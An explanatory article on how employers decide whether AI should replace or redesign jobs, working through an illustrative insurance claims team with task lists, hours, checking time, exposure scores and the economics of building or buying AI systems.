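# Replace the job or redesign it: how firms decide what AI does to a role

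## Jobs, tasks and the ways AI changes them

When artificial intelligence (AI) can do part of a job, the employer has to decide what happens to the rest of the job and to the person who holds it. The employer can cut some posts and spread the remaining work over fewer people, keep everyone and change what they do, or do some of each. It can also leave the current staff alone and hire fewer people the next year. Banks faced a version of this decision when cash machines took over much of what tellers did, and AI has brought it to most kinds of offices. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, found in its March report on how people use them that people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49% of jobs. The figure is based on tasks in the company's usage records, so it indicates how many jobs AI reaches but is a poor guide to how much of any one person's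 week it takes over.

In an illustrative example, an insurance company has a claims team of 40 people, each costing $60,000 a year in pay and overheads, or $2.4 million in total. As in a real claims team, handlers log new claims, check what the policy covers, chase missing documents, draft letters, work out how much to pay, and talk to customers whose homes or cars have been damaged. AI can draft the letters and read the policy wording, but the insurer would be more hesitant to let it tell a family that their policy does not cover a fire.

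### Tasks and roles

A task is a piece of work with its own output, such as drafting a letter, and a role is the set of tasks that one person does. Firms hire people for whole roles, but technology takes over individual tasks. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, by the economist Joshua Gans, starts from the same observation: a new technology rarely replaces a whole job at once, and instead changes who or what performs particular activities.

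If firms could buy labour task by task, they would stop paying people for each task as soon as a machine could do it. They mostly can't, because although people who do only one thing get good at it, every division of work adds a hand-off where somebody has to explain the case to the next person. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) summarises a line of theory, dating back to the 1970s, in which the trade-off between specialisation and coordination costs sets the boundaries of a job. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) adds the cost of idle skill, since a person who does a hard task and an easy one is paid at the hard task's rate all day. Many tasks also can't be bought separately. An insurer, for example, can't buy the knowledge of why a particular claimant stopped answering the phone. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) uses the term "task bundling" for jobs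 that need several tasks which can't be traded outside the relationship between one worker and one firm.

So AI saves part of each worker's time. Suppose it takes over a fifth of each handler's working time. Across the team of 40, that is the work of eight people, worth $480,000 a year, but no handler is superfluous, because each has only gained a free day a week. The insurer saves the $480,000 only if it ends eight posts and rearranges the work of the other 32. If it keeps everyone, it saves nothing on the payroll and has 40 working days a week to use for something else or leave unused.

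### Substitution and complementarity, automation and augmentation

Substitution means that AI does work that people did, so a firm needs less human labour for the same output. Complementarity means that AI makes the remaining human work more valuable. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the research, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) give self-checkout machines replacing cashiers as an example of substitution. Their example of complementarity is autopilot, which makes pilots' work more valuable as the system improves.

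Those two words describe what happens to the demand for people, while automation and augmentation describe how the work gets done. A firm automates a task when AI performs it in place of a person, as when software approves and pays a claim for a cracked windscreen without a handler looking at it. A firm augments a task when AI helps a person do it, as when software condenses a long medical file for the handler who will decide the claim.

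Automating a task can make the rest of a job more valuable, and a tool that augments workers can still reduce demand for them. In Gans's example, AI reviews routine documents for a lawyer, who then has more time to understand what the client wants and to test a strategy. The rest of the lawyer's work may be worth more as a result. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes an electrician who swaps a hand tool for an electric cable stripper. The tool automates nothing, but the electrician finishes each installation sooner. Whether electricians as a group gain depends on how far the price of an installation falls and how many more installations customers then order. If customers order no more than before, electricians will have less work.

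The effect on pay and employment also depends on which tasks are automated. Gans reports an argument by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson about an accounting clerk who no longer does the routine bookkeeping but still handles the exceptions, the problem-solving and the clients. The job is now harder and fewer people qualify for it, so pay can rise while employment falls. If the most demanding tasks are automated instead, more people can do the remaining work, so pay can fall while employment rises. An insurer that automates its simplest claims may therefore need fewer handlers but have to pay each of them more.

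### The task-based model

Economists usually add up these forces with a task-based model, much of which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed. The model treats production as a set of tasks that all have to be done. In the car plant that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues use as an example, workers have to weld the chassis and install the brakes, and extra welding can't make up for missing brakes. The firm can use either people or machines for each task, and it picks whichever is cheaper. As machines improve or their price falls, more tasks shift from people to machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, trace how this affects the demand for labour.

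When AI takes over a task, the immediate result is displacement, meaning that the people who did the task have less to do. If AI logs new claims, handlers no longer spend time logging them.

A gain in productivity works against this. The product now costs less to make, so the firm can lower its price, customers may buy more, and the firm then needs more people for the tasks it has not automated. The strength of this effect depends on how much more customers buy. A claims team that needs a fifth less labour per claim has to handle a quarter more claims to keep the same 40 people busy. Faster settlement doesn't cause more accidents, so the extra claims come only if better or cheaper service attracts more policyholders. The productivity effect is therefore likely to be weaker here than in, say, a law firm whose clients have been putting off legal advice because of the price.

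The remaining force is what Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement, the arrival of new tasks that people do better than machines. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson give the example of electricians, who had to learn to plan, install and maintain fibre-optic cabling when it was introduced. They distinguish this new work from a larger quantity of what people already do, and cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 were in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. AI has begun to create new tasks too. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that reading everything their AI agents produced would take even non-technical employees half the working week. Staff have responded with "meta-work", building tools to see what the agents are doing and supervising chains of them. A company that makes AI is not a typical workplace,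 but an insurer that uses software to write letters will also need someone to find out why the software keeps misreading one kind of policy.

The model does not predict which force is stronger. When Acemoglu and Restrepo applied it to American industry data, they attributed three decades of slower employment growth to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. The worst case for workers is "so-so automation", where the machine is only slightly better or cheaper than the person. The full displacement still occurs, with hardly any productivity gain to offset it. A firm may still adopt the machine for the small saving.

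The model compares the economy before and after a change and, in its basic form, assumes that people who lose one kind of work move smoothly into another. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that real workers go through spells of unemployment and often have the wrong skills for the jobs on offer. The model also leaves out the firm's costs of making the change, such as severance pay, retraining and months of disorder, so an employer has to add them.

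### Why "replace or augment" is too coarse

Whether AI will replace people or augment them has no single answer for a role made up of a dozen tasks, though managers and commentators often treat it as one question. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models a firm that gives each task to whichever available worker, human or AI, has the lowest risk-adjusted cost. For an AI system, this cost includes running costs, a share of development costs that shrinks as the firm uses the system more often, and allowances for unreliable output, rule breaches and damage to the firm's reputation. For a person, it includes pay, the cost of skill, and allowances for errors, absence and turnover. In the simplest version of the model, each task goes entirely to the cheaper candidate. Teams of people and AI still appear because the ranking changes from one task to the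 next. For example, AI might be cheaper for logging claims, where a mistake costs little to correct, while a person might be cheaper for refusing them, where a mistake can end in court.

The model holds the list of tasks and the firm's output fixed, so it cannot show how a role changes once some of its tasks have gone. Banerjee and colleagues distinguish four stages: exposure (how much of a role AI could in principle speed up or do), adoption of the technology, reassignment of tasks, and change in employment. A firm can go through the first three and still employ the same number of people.

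The same task can move between automation and augmentation. Anthropic's March report sorts conversations with Claude into five types of interaction and groups these under the two headings. Giving the model an instruction and taking the result is typical of automation, while asking it to check one's work counts as augmentation. Programmers had been working through coding tasks with Claude in conversation, but more of this work was shifting to automated workflows that called the model directly. The effect on workers also depends on how the tool is designed. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson imagine two AI systems for aircraft maintenance. One directs an untrained person with a screwdriver step by step, which makes the certified mechanic's skill nearly worthless. The other uses the mechanic's photographs and test data to suggest what to examine next and fills in the paperwork, so the mechanic can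 take on harder repairs. Either system gets the plane back in the air, but the airline's choice between them largely determines how much its mechanics' skills are worth.

Katherine Kellogg and Rama Ramakrishnan argue in MIT Sloan's *Stop debating automation vs. augmentation* that the debate made sense when AI helped employees with individual tasks, but is outdated now that AI agents carry out large parts of whole workflows under human supervision. They want leaders to ask how redesigned workflows can produce growth as well as savings. That is good advice, but firms still have to choose between automation and augmentation for each task. An insurer that has an agent handle a claim from start to finish still has to decide when the agent must stop and bring in a person, and it has to decide this separately for logging, valuing and refusing claims.

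### What the firm can do with the people

Once the insurer has decided which tasks AI will do, it knows roughly how many fewer hours its handlers will need for their current work. It can then choose what to do about their jobs, and it has more options than firing or keeping people.

Redundancy, which Americans call a layoff, means ending a post because the work no longer needs that person. It is the quickest way to lower the wage bill, and it lets the firm choose which posts go. Not replacing people who leave is slower, and the firm can't choose which posts it loses. If four of the 40 handlers resign or retire each year, losing eight posts takes two years, and the people who leave may be the ones the insurer most wants to keep.

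When a firm's workload is growing, AI can reduce hiring without reducing the number of staff. Suppose an insurer has 40 claims handlers and the number of claims rises by a quarter. Without AI it would need 50 handlers, but with a fifth of the work automated it can manage with the 40 it has. Mark Neely (2026) distinguishes reduced hiring from layoffs in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, which summarises Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), a set of interviews at 58 companies that use Anthropic's models. Those companies described few layoffs and a good deal of reduced hiring, and about a third of the reductions came from posts left empty after resignations.

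Redeployment moves a person into another existing role in the firm, for instance from claims to fraud investigation. It needs a vacancy and someone able to fill it. Redesign keeps the person in the role and changes which tasks it contains. In *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks*, a news report on the same interviews, Cawley (2026) quotes a description of redesign as a way to "shift people’s jobs toward the tasks that AI can’t yet accomplish". A redesigned role may not last, because AI may later become able to do those tasks too.

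A firm can also redesign a role in more than one way. Gans describes a hospital where AI has begun to read the scans that its radiologists used to read. The hospital could create one broad clinical role that combines advising other doctors with overseeing the AI, or it could have a senior clinician advise and a specialist oversee the AI. The two designs need different people.

Most firms with a sizeable team can combine these options. The insurer, where AI frees eight posts' worth of time, might leave three posts empty as people resign and move one handler to fraud investigation. That leaves 36 people to do the work of 32. Each has a little over half a day a week to spare, which could go to the calls to claimants that the team never had time to make.

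## Measuring how much of a role AI can do

The idea that AI frees a fifth of each handler's week was only an assumption, and an insurer has to measure the automatable share before it decides about people's jobs. This is the part of a role's working time that AI can take over to the required standard, minus the time people spend checking the results. To find it, the insurer lists the tasks in the role, counts the hours each one takes, sets a standard for each, tests AI on real cases and subtracts the checking time.

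### Listing the tasks and counting the hours

Task lists already exist for most jobs. O*NET, a public database sponsored by the US Department of Labor, breaks 923 occupations into 18,796 tasks, and most research on AI and jobs starts from it. Its entries describe an occupation across the whole United States, so the insurer's handlers have to remove the tasks they don't do and add any that are missing. Suppose they end up with six tasks: entering data, checking whether the policy covers the claim, writing letters, chasing third parties such as garages and hospitals, taking calls from claimants, and settling disputed claims.

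The next step is to estimate how many hours each task takes. O*NET records how often people do a task but not how long it takes them, so Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimated the durations in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*. They first asked a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, how long each task takes, but its estimates added up to more hours than people work. They then asked it only which of two tasks takes longer, and calculated durations that fitted those rankings and added up to a seven-hour day. An insurer has better evidence, because its claims software logs when a handler opens and closes a file, but it can also check that the hours add up to the working week. If the handlers' own estimates total 50 hours in a 40-hour week, some of them are wrong. In the example, the logs show a 40-hour week with 12 hours of data entry, 8 of cover checks, 8 of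 letters, 2 of chasing third parties, 6 of calls and 4 of disputed claims.

Counting tasks is much quicker than counting hours, but it can give a badly wrong answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that 29% of the tasks of forest and conservation workers were highly exposed to AI, but these tasks, such as tallying trees, took up only about 4% of working time. Counting tasks understated the exposure of actuaries, who calculate insurance risks and premiums, because the 37% of their tasks that were exposed took up 89% of their time. When the researchers ranked occupations by hours instead of tasks, 11 of the 25 most exposed dropped off the list, among them insurance claims and policy processing clerks. These clerks can update a record or process a claim quickly, and a few tasks that need judgement or contact with people fill more of their day.

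These are estimates, and the researchers compared their rankings with those of real workers in only five occupations, none of them claims work. But the estimates suggest that a team whose handlers spend 12 hours a week on data entry is unusual, so there is good reason to log the hours before planning around them.

The share of tasks AI can do also depends on how finely the list divides the work. AI can do four of the handler's six tasks, or 67%. If the insurer lists five kinds of letter as separate tasks, AI can do eight of ten, or 80%, although the handler's work hasn't changed.

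### Setting the standard and testing on real cases

For each task, the insurer writes down what counts as good enough before running any tests. The handlers' current performance is a sensible starting point, since they also mistype dates and misread policies. For data entry, the standard might be the handlers' error rate. For cover checks, the AI might have to agree with a senior handler as often as an ordinary handler does, with a separate and much lower limit on how often it wrongly tells customers that their policy doesn't cover them. A stricter standard usually costs more to reach, which matters when the insurer decides how far to automate each task.

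The test should use claims the insurer has already settled, drawn at random from a full year so that they include winter floods, illegible forms and files with missing pages. The AI gets only the documents the original handler had at the time, and a senior handler marks the AI's answers and the original handler's without knowing which is which. The sample has to be fairly large. If the AI makes no mistakes in 300 claims, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 500 mistakes a year for an insurer that handles 50,000 claims annually.

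The marker also has to look at the whole task. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed*, had AI models break each task into two to five smaller pieces and rate the task by the piece that takes most of the time. This keeps a quick piece that AI does well from deciding the task's rating. For example, a cover check might take ten minutes of reading the policy and forty minutes of working out when a pipe burst, so software that reads the policy perfectly would still leave most of the task undone.

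Teams often test AI on the cases closest to hand, which tend to be short and tidy. These tests overstate what the software can do, because it does worse on longer work. In a January 2026 report, Anthropic found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. The company also calculated how much of each occupation Claude could perform after allowing for its failures, and found that this changed which jobs appeared exposed.

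Hard cases take up more time than their number suggests. Suppose cover checks take eight hours a week, with four hours spent on the simple 80% of claims and four on the complicated 20%. If AI can handle only the simple claims, it will score 100% on a test of simple claims and 80% on a random sample, but only half of the hours can be automated. So the insurer has to record how long each test claim took the original handler and weight the results by time.

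### Subtracting the checking

In the example, AI meets the standard on the first four tasks across the full range of claims. Those tasks take up 30 hours of the 40-hour week, or 75%. Handlers still have to check some of the output and correct any errors.

| Task | Hours a week now | Hours AI can do | Hours of checking | Hours released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry | 12 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| Cover checks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
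| Letters | 8 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Chasing third parties | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Calls | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disputed claims | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 30 | 6 | 24 |

The automatable share, s, is the hours AI can do, minus the hours of checking, divided by the total hours:

s = (30 − 6) ÷ 40 = 0.60

So the share is 60%, and each handler has 16 hours of work left: 6 on calls, 4 on disputes and 6 on checking.

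Checking time depends on how much harm a mistake can do and how easy it is to spot. Sending a garage the same reminder twice does little harm, so nobody checks the reminders. Data entry takes only an hour to check, because software can flag a date of loss outside the policy period and a handler looks at the flagged entries. Reviewing cover checks takes three hours because a wrong answer can look right until someone opens the policy.

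Once checking is included, 40 handlers' worth of claims would still need 640 hours of human work a week, or 16 people, even if everything else went smoothly. If the insurer ignored the checking and relied on the 75% share, it might conclude that 10 people were enough, but they can supply only 400 hours. The insurer would also have to be sure that it could separate the four tasks from the calls and disputes without making those harder, which it can't tell from the hours.

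Checking can also take more time as AI does more. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, Anthropic's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and human attention had become the bottleneck. An insurer that starts sending customers three updates instead of one will have more letters to check than in the test, so it should measure checking time again once the system is running.

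### How researchers score whole occupations

A firm could avoid this work by looking up a published exposure score for claims handlers. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, set out the rule that most such scores follow. A task counts as exposed if access to a language model, or to software built on one, would at least halve the time a person needs for it without loss of quality. In the version that other researchers use most, OpenAI's GPT-4 applied the rule to the tasks in O*NET. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could halve the time, 0.5 if that would take additional software or the ability to read images, and 0 otherwise.

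An occupation's score is the weighted average of its tasks' scores. Eloundou and colleagues gave full weight to tasks that O*NET lists as core to the job and half weight to the rest. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that such coarse weights treat central and peripheral tasks as if they took equal time. It also updates the rule to cover AI agents that can use a browser and ordinary office software, since the 2023 ratings were based on much weaker systems.

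If tasks are weighted by hours, the claims handler's exposure under this rule depends heavily on the 0.5 score. Letters would probably score 1, because any chatbot can draft them. Data entry, cover checks and chasing third parties would score 0.5, because the AI needs a connection to the insurer's own systems. Calls and disputes would score 0. The handler's exposure is then (8 × 1 + 22 × 0.5) ÷ 40, or 47.5%. It would be 20% if tasks that need extra software got no credit, and 75% if they got full credit.

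Mouchel and colleagues did the same for the American workforce, counting workers as exposed if their occupation scored above 0.5. With the original ratings, 5.5 million workers were exposed when tasks needing extra software or image-reading got no credit, 36.2 million when they got half credit and 74.1 million when they got full credit. They argue that no data can settle which figure is right, because the answer depends on how much to count a speed-up that requires software nobody has built. An insurer can avoid this problem because it knows which software it has and can ask what the rest would cost.

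The ratings also depend on the rater and the evidence used. Mouchel and colleagues gave seven newer AI models recent news, research and information about working conditions, and adjusted the results to fit records of how people use Claude. With this method, court reporters' exposure fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and paralegals' rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

Even a perfectly accurate exposure score would not measure the share of a job that AI can automate. A task counts as fully exposed even if AI only halves the time it takes, so a job could score 75% when AI would save only 37.5% of the working week. *GPTs are GPTs* found that AI could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, and at least half of the tasks of about 19%. According to *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs*, in the newsletter aleximas, people who hear that a job is "80% exposed" mistakenly imagine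 80% of it disappearing.

### Where "high risk" begins

Some studies also set a threshold above which they consider a job at high risk. The best-known example is Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2017). As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe it, machine-learning experts labelled a selection of whole occupations as automatable or not, and Frey and Osborne then used a computer model trained on those labels and O*NET data to classify the others. They called an occupation high-risk if its estimated probability of automation was above 70%, and 47% of American employment was in this category.

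In a 2018 study for the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini kept the 70% line but found only 14% of jobs above it across 32 countries. They used individual workers' reports of what they did, which often differ between people with the same job title. The two studies also covered different countries, so method doesn't explain the whole gap. In both, 70% is the estimated chance that a job can be automated, so a handler whose job was over the line could not infer that AI would do 70% of the work.

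The current index of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, sorts occupations into four gradients of exposure to generative AI, with two further categories for minimal exposure and none (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025, *Generative AI and Jobs*). To build it, 1,640 workers in Poland rated how far AI could automate their tasks, and the researchers compared the resulting 52,558 ratings of 2,861 tasks with the views of international experts. The ILO's list of occupations has no weights for tasks, so the index counts a two-hour task the same as a twelve-hour one. Párraga Pérez (2025), in *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*, reports that about 25% of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure and 3.3% are in the highest gradient. The ILO says in its announcement, *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed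 by GenAI*, that AI is more likely to transform these jobs than to replace them.

A government deciding where to offer retraining can use a list like this to choose which occupations to look at first, and a firm can use it to choose which teams to measure. But none of these cut-offs marks the point at which cutting posts becomes profitable. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that exposure scores leave out wages, prices and the cost of investment, and assume that the work process stays as it is. They also find no agreement on what a high score means. It might mean that the occupation will disappear, or only that people will need retraining to stay in it. An insurer may have good reasons to cut posts when the automatable share is 30%, or to keep everybody when it is 80%, depending on what it can do with the freed hours.

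Scores don't transfer well from one workplace to another either. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, had a language model rate whether automating the same 18,797 tasks was feasible under local conditions in 124 countries. In low-income countries, 43.2% of the ratings changed from exposed under American conditions to not exposed under local ones, against 6.7% in high-income countries. Digital records and connected systems made automation more feasible, while reliance on local knowledge and trusted relationships made it less feasible. Insurers in the same city can also differ in these ways. One that keeps its older policies as scanned paper will benefit much less from automated cover checks than a rival with a clean database, though both employ people with the same job title.

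### What people already use AI for

Records of what people do with AI give a more grounded measure. Anthropic used such records in a labour-market study to calculate what it calls observed exposure. A task counts if Eloundou and colleagues rated it feasible for AI and people use Claude for it at work often enough. Tasks that Claude does automatically count in full, and tasks where it assists a person count half. Anthropic then averages across tasks, weighting each by the time it takes.

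Observed exposure was far below the theoretical scores. In computing and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but observed exposure was 33%. Data entry keyers, whose work is closest to the largest part of a handler's week, had an observed exposure of 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had an observed exposure of zero. Anthropic suggests that the limits of the models, legal constraints, the need for particular software and the time it takes people to verify results can all hold back use. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rate authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic had not seen anybody use Claude for it.

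Part of that gap follows from how Anthropic defines the measure. As Mouchel and colleagues point out, a task rated as unexposed in 2023 can't count, however much people use Claude for it. The measure also leaves out use of other companies' models and of AI built into specialist software, such as an insurer's claims system. The researchers found recorded use for only 7.6% of the tasks they could match, but people may be doing some of the others with another tool.

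Unlike the theoretical score, observed exposure is slightly correlated with employment forecasts. For every ten additional percentage points of observed exposure, the US government's forecast of an occupation's growth to 2034 was 0.6 points lower. Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, though it found tentative signs of slower hiring of people aged 22 to 25.

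Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 Claude users for the latest edition of its Economic Index, published in June. They estimated what share of their tasks AI could do entirely on its own, and the company linked their answers to records of how they used Claude. Across occupations, their estimates were mostly higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure. Nearly six in ten expected the share to grow within a year, so a firm will need to repeat its own measurement as AI improves.

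About 30% of the people who answered had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American employees, and only 12% were women. People who had worked for at least 15 years put the share about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year. Anthropic thinks this may be because experienced workers know things about their work that are hard for AI to pick up. People who handed whole tasks over to Claude gave higher estimates than those who worked through tasks with it. An insurer that surveys its claims team should expect the same spread, and if it asks only the enthusiasts who volunteered for the pilot, its estimate will probably be too high.

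## Choosing how far to automate each task

The automatable share of 60% came from testing a single AI system. The insurer could pay for a more accurate system, which would leave its handlers less to check and correct, or save money with a less accurate one and have them do more of that work. So it also has to decide how accurate a system to pay for on each task.

In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) model a firm as choosing the level of automation that costs least. The firm can leave a task entirely to people, or automate it fully, so that nobody has to do the part AI can do. It can also automate the task partially, with AI doing some of the work and a person completing or correcting it. For example, software might narrow a long list of possible diagnoses to three and leave a radiologist to choose among them.

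### What accuracy costs and what it saves

Suppose a firm pays people W a year to do a task, and AI could in principle do a proportion d of it. If the firm's AI system takes over a proportion r of that part and costs K a year, then

cost with AI = W × (1 − d × r) + K

The task costs W without AI, so the firm gains W × d × r − K. A more accurate system raises both r and K, and the firm has to find the level of accuracy that makes the gain largest.

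Part of K is fixed because, in the model, the engineers who build and maintain the system cost the same however accurate it is. The rest grows with accuracy, because a better system needs more labelled examples, longer training or a larger model, and each addition helps less than the one before. AI researchers call this pattern a scaling law. To measure it, Li and colleagues adapted an image-recognition model to new pictures under 80 combinations of data, model size and number of categories, repeating each 50 times.

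For a task with two categories, such as deciding whether a part is defective, they estimated that a modest system could do 80% of the human work. A system with four times as many images, five times as many training steps and a model 20 times as large could do 91%. Training computation is proportional to steps times model size, so the larger system needed about a hundred times as much computation to gain 11 percentage points. For a task with 500 categories, the same upgrade raised the share from 35% to 75%.

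Li and colleagues use uncertainty to convert accuracy into working time in their model. Suppose a claim could fall under any of eight sections of a policy, all equally likely. A handler can find the right one with three yes-or-no questions, since each halves the list. If AI cuts the list to two sections, one question is left, so the AI has done two-thirds of the work. But firms rarely demand perfection. If a firm accepts the small doubt that its own staff usually leave, equivalent to half a question here, they would have resolved only two and a half questions. The AI has resolved two of those, so r is 80%.

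This conversion assumes that people's time is proportional to the uncertainty they have to resolve. Li and colleagues support this with experiments from the 1950s, in which people reacted more slowly to more uncertain choices, and with later work on reading times. But reading an insurance policy is very different from reacting to a choice in a laboratory, and a handler may spend most of the time finding the right document.

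Under this assumption, each reduction in uncertainty saves the same amount of labour as the last but costs more to achieve. The firm should therefore improve the system until the next gain would cost more than the labour it saves. If it reaches that point before the system is as accurate as its staff, partial automation is cheapest. If improvements still save more than they cost when the system matches the staff, the firm automates the task fully. It does not automate the task at all if even the best system saves less than its total cost, including fixed costs.

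### The same task in three insurers

Cover checks take each handler eight hours a week, and an hour a week of one handler's time costs $1,500 a year. Suppose a system to do these checks has a fixed cost of $100,000 a year, plus an accuracy cost that rises as shown in the table below. The hours saved are net of the time people spend checking the system's answers, so saving all eight would require a system reliable enough for the insurer to use its answers unchecked. The table shows the yearly gain after the fixed and accuracy costs for insurers with 10, 40 and 400 handlers. The figures are invented and, for simplicity, leave out the cost of running the system on each claim.

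| Hours saved per handler each week | Accuracy cost a year | Gain with 10 handlers | Gain with 40 handlers | Gain with 400 handlers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 8 | $20,000 | −$75,000 | $60,000 | $1,680,000 |
| 5 of 8 | $80,000 | −$105,000 | $120,000 | $2,820,000 |
| 7 of 8 | $280,000 | −$275,000 | $40,000 | $3,820,000 |
| 8 of 8 | $800,000 | −$780,000 | −$420,000 | $3,900,000 |

The insurer with 10 handlers should leave the task to people, since every version of the system loses money. With 40 handlers, the best choice is the system that saves five hours and leaves three, which is what the insurer measured in its test. A better system that saves seven hours would still turn a profit, but the two extra hours would cost $200,000 a year and save only $120,000. An insurer that asked only whether the better system pays for itself would buy it and give up $80,000 a year.

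With 400 handlers, the same two hours are worth $1.2 million. Automating even the last hour costs $520,000 and saves $600,000, so the large insurer automates cover checks in full. All three insurers have the same task, technology and wages, and only the number of handlers differs.

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "minimum viable scale" for the size at which AI and people cost the same. In this example it is 24 handlers, where the five-hour system saves the $180,000 it costs. Full automation becomes the best choice only at about 350 handlers. Their own example is a bakery whose five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their working time checking ingredients. A camera system that spotted spoiled food could save at most about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build and maintain.

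### How much work is worth automating

Li and colleagues applied their model to computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, because researchers have measured its costs in the most detail. They used 420 tasks in 263 American occupations, such as inspecting X-ray images of hand luggage. To find out how accurate a system would have to be, they asked people how often workers make mistakes on each task. The researchers describe the 3,778 respondents as domain experts, but recruited them online in 2023 and relied on them to say which jobs they knew. Each task's figure is the average of about ten answers. An AI model, GPT-4o, estimated how many separate visual decisions each task involves and how many categories each decision has, and five researchers reviewed its estimates. The researchers then used data on wages and firm sizes to estimate how much labour each firm could save.

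The fixed cost comes from a single IBM project, a forecasting system for a client. At 2024 pay, such a system would cost about $2.14 million to build and $295,000 a year to maintain, or $3.49 million over five years with future costs discounted by 5% a year. To recover that, it would have to replace about $767,000 worth of work a year, or nearly 13 people at the insurer's $60,000 each. Data entry, the handlers' largest task, takes up the time of 12 people, so the insurer would lose money by building its own system to read claim forms, even if the system made no mistakes and the data and computing were free.

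When each firm has to build its own system, only 10.8% of the pay for the visual part of these tasks is worth automating, 8.4% through partial automation and 2.4% through full automation. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, so the 10.8% comes from a small number of very large employers.

The result is very different when firms share a system. If one system serves a whole industry group, 96.7% of the pay is worth automating. If one serves the entire American economy, 99.6% is, including 95.8 percentage points through full automation. Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest outcome in the long run, but their figures support this mainly for firms that build their own systems. Even with systems shared across the economy, the automated work would account for less than 4% of all American pay, because most jobs involve little work that a vision system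 could do.

How far AI takes over a task depends on the task's difficulty as well as on scale. Airport security screeners spend about 24% of their time on visual tasks with few categories, and AI would take over nearly all of that work if systems were shared across an industry group. Wildlife biologists spend about 13% of their time on visual tasks but may have to tell some 250 species apart. AI would take over less than half of that work and would not fully automate any of the tasks.

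In *AI and Scale*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the influence of scale from that of other factors. In their general theory of automation, every task has its own fixed cost, so AI's advantage over people depends on the volume of the task as well as the cost per unit. When they applied the theory to computer vision, scale accounted for about 63% of the variation in that advantage across tasks. They project that by 2035 vision AI will reach 23% of American firms, employing 60% of workers, which would mean that most firms without it are small.

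A firm should therefore add up the hours it spends on a task across all its departments. In their firm-level analysis, Li and colleagues assume that each system serves one occupation, but an insurer's underwriters, who decide whom to insure and at what price, may read many of the same documents as its claims handlers. Two teams that are each too small to justify a system might justify one together.

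### Why the estimate fell from 23% to 11%

Two years earlier, Svanberg and colleagues estimated that 23% of the pay for vision tasks was worth automating, a figure that is still widely known. They assumed a firm would either build a system that matched human accuracy and replaced people on the whole task, or build none. Under that assumption, the insurer with 40 handlers would leave cover checks entirely to people, although partial automation would earn it $120,000 a year.

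Allowing partial automation gives firms an additional way to save money, so on its own it could only have raised the estimate. The estimate fell because other assumptions changed:

- **Engineering:** the same IBM project costs about $2.9 million over five years in the 2024 study and $3.49 million in the 2026 one, which adjusts for higher pay.
- **Training:** the later study has firms retrain the system six times a year instead of once, and pay for a thousand rounds of trial training before launch.
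- **Accuracy:** the earlier study used the lowest accuracy at which an employer would still consider a worker fit for the job. The later one used workers' typical accuracy, which is higher and costs more to match.
- **Savings:** the earlier study counted the pay for the whole task, whereas the later one counts only the part that depends on sight, so there is less to set against the fixed cost.

It is unclear how much each change contributed. The fall comes from stricter assumptions about what a system must do and what it costs, so it does not show that AI became a worse investment between 2024 and 2026.

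The two studies have similar findings about scale. Svanberg and colleagues found that even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work, while a single system serving the whole country would be cheaper than people for 88% of such work. They doubted that vendors would reach that scale soon, because selling to many separate firms is slow and expensive, and firms may not want to share the data such a system needs. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays also may not be able to find tumours in ultrasounds.

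### What carries over to models that firms buy ready-made

The insurer probably won't train a model. It can pay a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic for each use of a general model that already reads and writes well. The vendor spreads the cost of training over all its customers, so the insurer avoids most of the $3.49 million. This is close to the case in which one system serves the whole economy.

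Some fixed cost remains, because someone has to connect the model to the claims software, write its instructions, test it on old claims and repeat the tests when policies change. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* argues that off-the-shelf models still leave firms with expensive customisation to do, but it draws on the 2024 vision study, and customisation has become easier for work with text. Svanberg and colleagues describe a manufacturer that wanted software to recognise its own spare parts from customers' photographs, which no general model would have learned to do. An insurer can instead include the policy wording with each question.

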